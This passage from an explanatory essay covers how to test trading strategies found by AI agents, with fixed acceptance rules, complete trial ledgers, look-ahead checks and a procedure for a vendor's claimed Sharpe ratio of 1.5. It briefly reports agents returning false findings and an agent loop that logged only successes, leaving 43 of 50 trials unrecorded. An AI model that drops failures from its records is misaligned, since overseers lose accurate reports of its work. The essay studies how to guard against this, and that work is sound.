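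The task may also explain why an opinion about the hypothesis had little effect on Bertran and colleagues' agents but a large effect on Liu's. Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity to estimate, while Liu's agents chose both the predictor and the standard of proof, and many of the signals were weak enough for either verdict to seem reasonable. Liu's sentences about the hypothesis also cited earlier research, which deserves more weight than an opinion. But Liu also used newer models, and neither study varied the task and the model together, so this explanation is untested.

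The newer results also don't support Allen and Peterson's idea that more capable models give in more. In the simulated trial, Opus reported fewer false findings than the less capable Sonnet, and Sol reported fewer than Luna. This doesn't refute the idea, because the models were asked for any finding rather than a particular one.

An investor can't safely rely on an error rate from any of these studies, but could measure one. The investor could simulate 100 return histories with no pattern in them, give each to the same agent with the same prompt, and count how often it recommends a strategy. If it recommends one 30 times, the false-positive rate is probably between 22% and 40%. The investor would have to repeat the test after changing the prompt or the model.

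## Fixed rules and complete records in place of judgement

One sentence in the prompt can change an agent's error rate, and an agent told to meet a 5% standard must still count its own tests. Alternatively, the agent can propose strategies while an ordinary program tests each one, records the result and applies an acceptance rule that nobody can change afterwards. The program always makes the same decision on the same inputs, so a different model or prompt can change only which strategies are proposed.

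### Tools that exclude look-ahead

*What survives honest evaluation?* tested this arrangement with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agent builds a strategy by calling tools rather than writing code. The tools add approved ingredients, such as a share's price trend over the past year, combine them, and turn the result into a portfolio. No approved ingredient uses future prices, and the program acts on each signal a day later, so the agent cannot look ahead through the data.

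When the agent makes an invalid call, the program returns an error and the agent tries again. Of 100 proposals from each model, 99 from GPT-4.1 and 80 from Sonnet 5 were valid. A version that wrote out each strategy without these checks produced no valid proposals in 60 attempts. The restriction therefore made the search more productive, although it also excludes any strategy that can't be built from the approved ingredients.

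Every valid proposal goes through the same program, which runs the backtest and records it in a complete ledger of trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio then uses the number of trials and the spread of their results from the ledger, both of which an outsider would have to guess. The agent sees results only for the design years, while the program keeps later years for evaluation.

### What passed and what failed

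The first tests used 453 large US companies, with 2017–2021 for design and 2022–2025 for evaluation. GPT-4.1's search recorded 102 trials in the ledger. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design years, against a luck threshold of 1.21. This gave a deflated ratio of 0.86, below the required 0.95. In the evaluation years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18 and it gained 4.7%, while an equal-weighted portfolio of the shares gained 40.8%. The probability of backtest overfitting had been only 0.01, because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner still outranked them.

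Sonnet 5's best strategy fell from 0.44 to −0.33. Five shorter GPT-4.1 searches of 18 trials each found strategies with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70 in the evaluation years, but none of these strategies had a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.29.

A second set of tests used 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, with 2007–2016 for design and 2017–2025 for evaluation:

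| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design | Sharpe ratio, evaluation | 95% interval, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 |
| Equal holdings of all 39 funds | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 |
| Trend-following rule | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.13 to 1.24 |
| Random portfolio | −0.57 | 0.55 | −0.06 to 1.18 |
| Agent's best strategy | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.82 to 0.33 |

The study certifies a strategy if its interval for the evaluation years lies entirely above zero. Both passive holdings in the table met this standard, as did gold in a separate test. No strategy that a model discovered met it in either market, and the author's own trading system for gold, tested under the same rules, did not meet it either.

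The contrast partly reflects how long each test lasted. A Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.33 over nine years and 0.5 over four. The strategies from the five shorter searches had about the same Sharpe ratios in 2022–2025 as the passive holdings did (0.60 and 0.67). Four years is too short to certify any of those strategies, but the test doesn't show that they are worthless.

A different search space produced a less negative result. In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent propose 280 formulas based on company accounts and tested them with a fixed program. Of these, 159 were significant, 38 added something independent of the others, and roughly 6 to 9 passed the strictest tests. However, the agent revised its ideas using results from 1963–2024, and the later tests used the same history, so the formulas that passed still need to be tested on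 new data.

### A Sharpe ratio of 35

*What survives honest evaluation?* also planted a strategy with access to the next day's return, using an ingredient the agent could not select. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design years and 51.5 in the evaluation years. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, and the study reports that the strategy also passed the test for overfitting.

Both tests check for luck, so they don't flag a Sharpe ratio of 35, which is too high to come from luck. A strategy that uses tomorrow's return also outperforms in every part of the history, so its rank never falls. A holdout doesn't expose the leak either if the same leak affects the holdout data.

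A Sharpe ratio of 35 is obviously suspect, but a smaller leak could look like skill. A leak that added 15 percentage points a year to a worthless strategy with 10% volatility would produce the vendor's Sharpe ratio of 1.5. If the vendor had tried nothing else, the deflated ratio would be 0.9996. An evaluator that relied on these tools alone would give some of its highest scores to contaminated backtests, so it has to check for look-ahead separately.

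Programs can do much of that checking. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses a test like Wang's, which alters or deletes prices after a chosen date and checks whether earlier signals change. One common mistake is to request the price from 200 days earlier when the backtest has only reached day 50. Some software then silently counts back from the end of the file and returns a future price.

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) compares this kind of test with a checker that reads the structure of the code. The checker missed none of 33 planted leaks, while the test, which compared two runs, missed 18. Fonseca also proves that no checker can certify every program. Fonseca's checker works when the date on which each figure becomes available doesn't depend on the figures themselves, and it rejects some programs that have no leaks.

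### A threshold that the search can lower

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, put the acceptance rule inside the search. A candidate counted as a discovery only if it beat the luck threshold for all the trials so far and passed again at the end. With this rule, 36 of 37 searches reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy.

In the evaluation years, the interval for every selected strategy included zero, whether or not the rule was applied. But these intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side, so the interval for a strategy with a moderate edge could also have included zero. Gençay planted no genuine strategy in the searches, so the study can't measure how often the rule would reject a genuine strategy.

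A rule based on the ledger can also create a loophole, because adding trials can lower the luck threshold. The threshold depends on the number of trials and the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. With 30 trials and a standard deviation of 0.6, it is about 1.24. Adding 30 trials with average Sharpe ratios doubles the count but cuts the standard deviation to about 0.42, so the threshold falls to 0.99. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 would then pass, even though the added trials provide no new evidence about it.

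When Gençay added 30 such trials to replays of recorded searches, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the spread reduced the fall to 0.05, and allowing the threshold only to rise prevented it. Similar trials can also make the threshold too high. In these searches, 100 trials were equivalent to only 6 to 8 independent trials by one measure and 10 to 32 by another. Counting all 100 made the threshold 0.19 to 0.36 higher than using an effective count would have.

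### A holdout that opens once

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program that also limits access to the final data. Before the model makes its first proposal, the program calculates a hash of the data, costs, trial budget and acceptance rules. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Any change to the rules starts a new campaign. Each ledger entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so the hashes no longer match if anyone later edits or deletes an entry.

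The model proposes each trade in a fixed format, and the program rejects near-duplicates. A candidate must make enough trades and be profitable after costs, even when higher costs are assumed. Its gain must also be large enough that a few lucky weeks are unlikely to explain it. Up to three candidates move from the discovery period to a validation period. The last stage is a holdout that can be used only once. The program writes a permanent receipt before opening the holdout, and the holdout counts as used even if the computer then crashes.

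In its thirteenth run, the model found a strategy for options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index. On Mondays and Tuesdays, the strategy sold a pair of options, a trade that would lose money if the fund fell far enough that day.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Profit per trade, as a share of the gap between the two options' strike prices | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
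| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The strategy still made a small profit in the holdout and passed eight of nine rules, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it. A system that accepted any strategy with a validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have approved it.

However, the holdout lasted only about six months, so the annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. A strategy with a true ratio of 2 could easily have shown 0.26. This is a good reason not to buy the strategy, but it doesn't prove that the results of the first two stages were entirely luck.

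A good result is also stronger evidence when the final period was not used for selection. *AQuA* (2026), an agent-based trading research system, reports Sharpe ratios of 2.15 and 2.50 for 2021–2025, but acknowledges that it protects less well against using that period for selection than against the other kind of leakage it considers.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

An obvious objection to fixed rules is that they check only for errors someone has thought of. Zhang lists several that got past the rules at first:

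- An options strategy passed every validation rule with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, although 56% of its gain came from the market's own rise.
- Four trading rules for funds passed the discovery stage. Some bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise, so the profit came from owning the funds while they were going up.
- The only success among 138 tests on a prediction market used trading volume from the same period it was meant to predict.
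- One candidate used up its holdout before anyone had measured the trading costs it depended on.

Zhang changed the procedure in response to each of these. This is the best reply to the objection, because once a person or model notices a flaw, the procedure can check every later candidate for it. But someone who writes a rule after seeing the results can fit it to those results, so the new rule must also be tested on fresh data.

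The whole system also needs testing. Pan, Ding and Giesecke (2026), in *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing*, note that a system that accepts only a few candidates may be sound, have a leak, or have been lucky with its data. They propose rerunning the whole search as of a series of past dates and checking how the strategies found in each run performed afterwards. This tests the rules as well as the strategies, though the model's training data may include what happened after those dates.

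After about two dozen campaigns, Zhang had two findings that passed. Shares with more trading away from the public exchanges did worse afterwards, and the shares that fell most on days when the whole market crashed tended to recover. Zhang found the second while testing the hypothesis that unusual moves would continue, so it needs a fresh test more than the first does.

### How many real effects the rules reject

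Strict rules also reject genuine strategies when the evidence for them is weak. Zheng measured this effect by mixing genuine strategies into pools of worthless ones, such as five among 40, over 322 simulated trading days. Four rules required each strategy to make a profit in at least three of four sub-periods, remain profitable without its five best days, have enough observations, and have a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95.

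The table gives results for pools built on real market returns. The "true Sharpe ratio" is for returns above the market's and is converted from the study's t-statistics.

| True Sharpe ratio of the genuine strategies | Best performer in the pool was genuine | Rules accepted a genuine strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 81% | 7% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 39% |
| 3.5 | 99.7% | 98% |

With little more than a year of data, the rules almost always missed strategies with a true ratio of 1.3, close to what the vendor claims. To check whether the rules did more than reject nearly everything, Zheng compared them with a control that randomly decided whether to accept the best performer, at the same acceptance rate as the rules. In one weak-signal setting, 20% of the strategies the control accepted were worthless, compared with none of those the rules accepted. Zheng writes that the rules eliminate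 false discoveries when signals are weak, but at the weakest level tested, 40% of the few strategies they accepted were worthless.

Zheng concludes that the rules are a burden with no benefit when signals are strong, because the best performer is then nearly always genuine. That conclusion depends on every pool containing genuine strategies. In a pool with none, the best performer is always worthless, and an investor doesn't know whether the pool the vendor searched contained any.

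Whether to use the rules therefore depends on what share of pools contain genuine strategies and how much each kind of mistake costs. At a true ratio of 1.3, if every pool contains genuine strategies, the rules are worth using only if buying a worthless strategy loses more than about four times what buying a genuine one earns. If only one pool in ten contains any, and the rules accept almost nothing from the others, the rules are worth using once that loss exceeds about 8% of the gain.

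Strict rules reject fewer genuine strategies when there is more data. In simulations by Santoni and colleagues, five checks together passed 17% of searches that contained a genuine strategy when the history covered five years, and 73% when it covered 20. No search consisting only of noise passed, though with 60 searches per setting the true rate could be as high as 6%. A program should distinguish "not enough evidence" from "worthless", so that an investor knows when waiting for more data might help.

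### Trials outside the ledger

A ledger covers only the trials that pass through it. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) compared two ways of recording an agent's machine learning experiments. A loop that logged only successes left no record of 43 of 50 trials, while a program outside the agent's control recorded all 50. The program marks each trial as pending before it starts, so a trial that crashes still leaves an entry.

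This prevents an agent from dropping its failures, but a vendor can still run 1,000 trials on another computer and enter only the winner. A chain of hashes would not reveal the missing trials, because it only shows whether anyone has edited the ledger. Even an honestly kept record can cover too little. Zhang's QQQ strategy came from a thirteenth run, so a count for that run alone would leave out the earlier attempts.

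One approach is to count every version the vendor could have tried. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) multiplies the number of options for each setting by one another and by the number of random seeds, then deflates its results for all 14,580 combinations, including any it did not run. None of its performance gains survive the deflation. If the hypothetical vendor's software allowed averages of 10 to 200 days and five stop-loss levels, the vendor could have tried 955 versions, and the deflated ratio would be about 0.54. This count probably overstates the search, because neighbouring settings make similar trades, but it also omits other kinds of strategy.

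Another option is to report the result for several possible numbers of trials. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, documents at least eight variants but has no record of the true number, so it also calculates the deflated Sharpe ratio for larger numbers. The vendor's Sharpe ratio of 1.5 passes the 0.95 standard for up to about 13 independent trials. It would pass if the vendor reported eight trials, but about six more unreported ones would be enough to make it fail.

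The strongest test of a trading rule is its returns after the vendor deposits the final version with a third party, because earlier trials can't influence those returns. The third party must disclose every rule the vendor deposits, or the vendor could deposit 100 and advertise only the best.

### A procedure for the vendor's claim

An outside investor often has no right to see the code or the ledger. A vendor that wants to protect its method could let an independent examiner run the checks and release only the results. The procedure below assumes that the vendor either agrees to such an examination or gives the investor access to the code and the ledger.

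| Step | Who does it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Set the starting odds, the costs of a bad purchase and a missed opportunity, and the acceptance rule |
| 2 | Vendor | Deposit the final rule with a third party, and supply the code, the data as they stood on each date, the trial log and the daily returns of every trial |
| 3 | Fixed program | Reproduce the Sharpe ratio of 1.5, deduct realistic costs and market exposure, and change the data after each decision date to check for look-ahead |
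| 4 | Model | Read the code, log and brochure with a list of known flaws, citing the lines behind each concern |
| 5 | Person | Check those lines, look for flaws that are not on the list, and ask the vendor about gaps |
| 6 | Fixed program | Calculate the deflated ratio for the disclosed trial count and for larger ones, and the probability of overfitting |
| 7 | Third party and fixed program | Record returns after the deposit and judge them once, on a date set in advance |
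| 8 | Person | Decide whether to invest, and how much |

The model looks for problems but does not decide, because some models that Ulesov and colleagues tested flagged sound backtests even when those models had a list of flaws.

Suppose the backtest passes steps 3 to 5. With the starting odds used earlier, the chance that the strategy is genuine is about 93% if the log credibly shows a single trial, but 12% if it shows 100 independent trials. New returns from a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 would add about 4.9 decibans of evidence a year on average, so raising the chance from 12% to 90% would take nearly four years. With 1,000 independent trials, reaching 90% would take about five and a half years.

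If the vendor refuses access, the model can still extract the figures from the brochure, and the program can calculate the verdict for different trial counts. The investor can ask the vendor to deposit the rule without revealing it, and then wait. If the vendor refuses that too, next year's brochure may describe a different strategy, so the investor should treat its results as newly selected.
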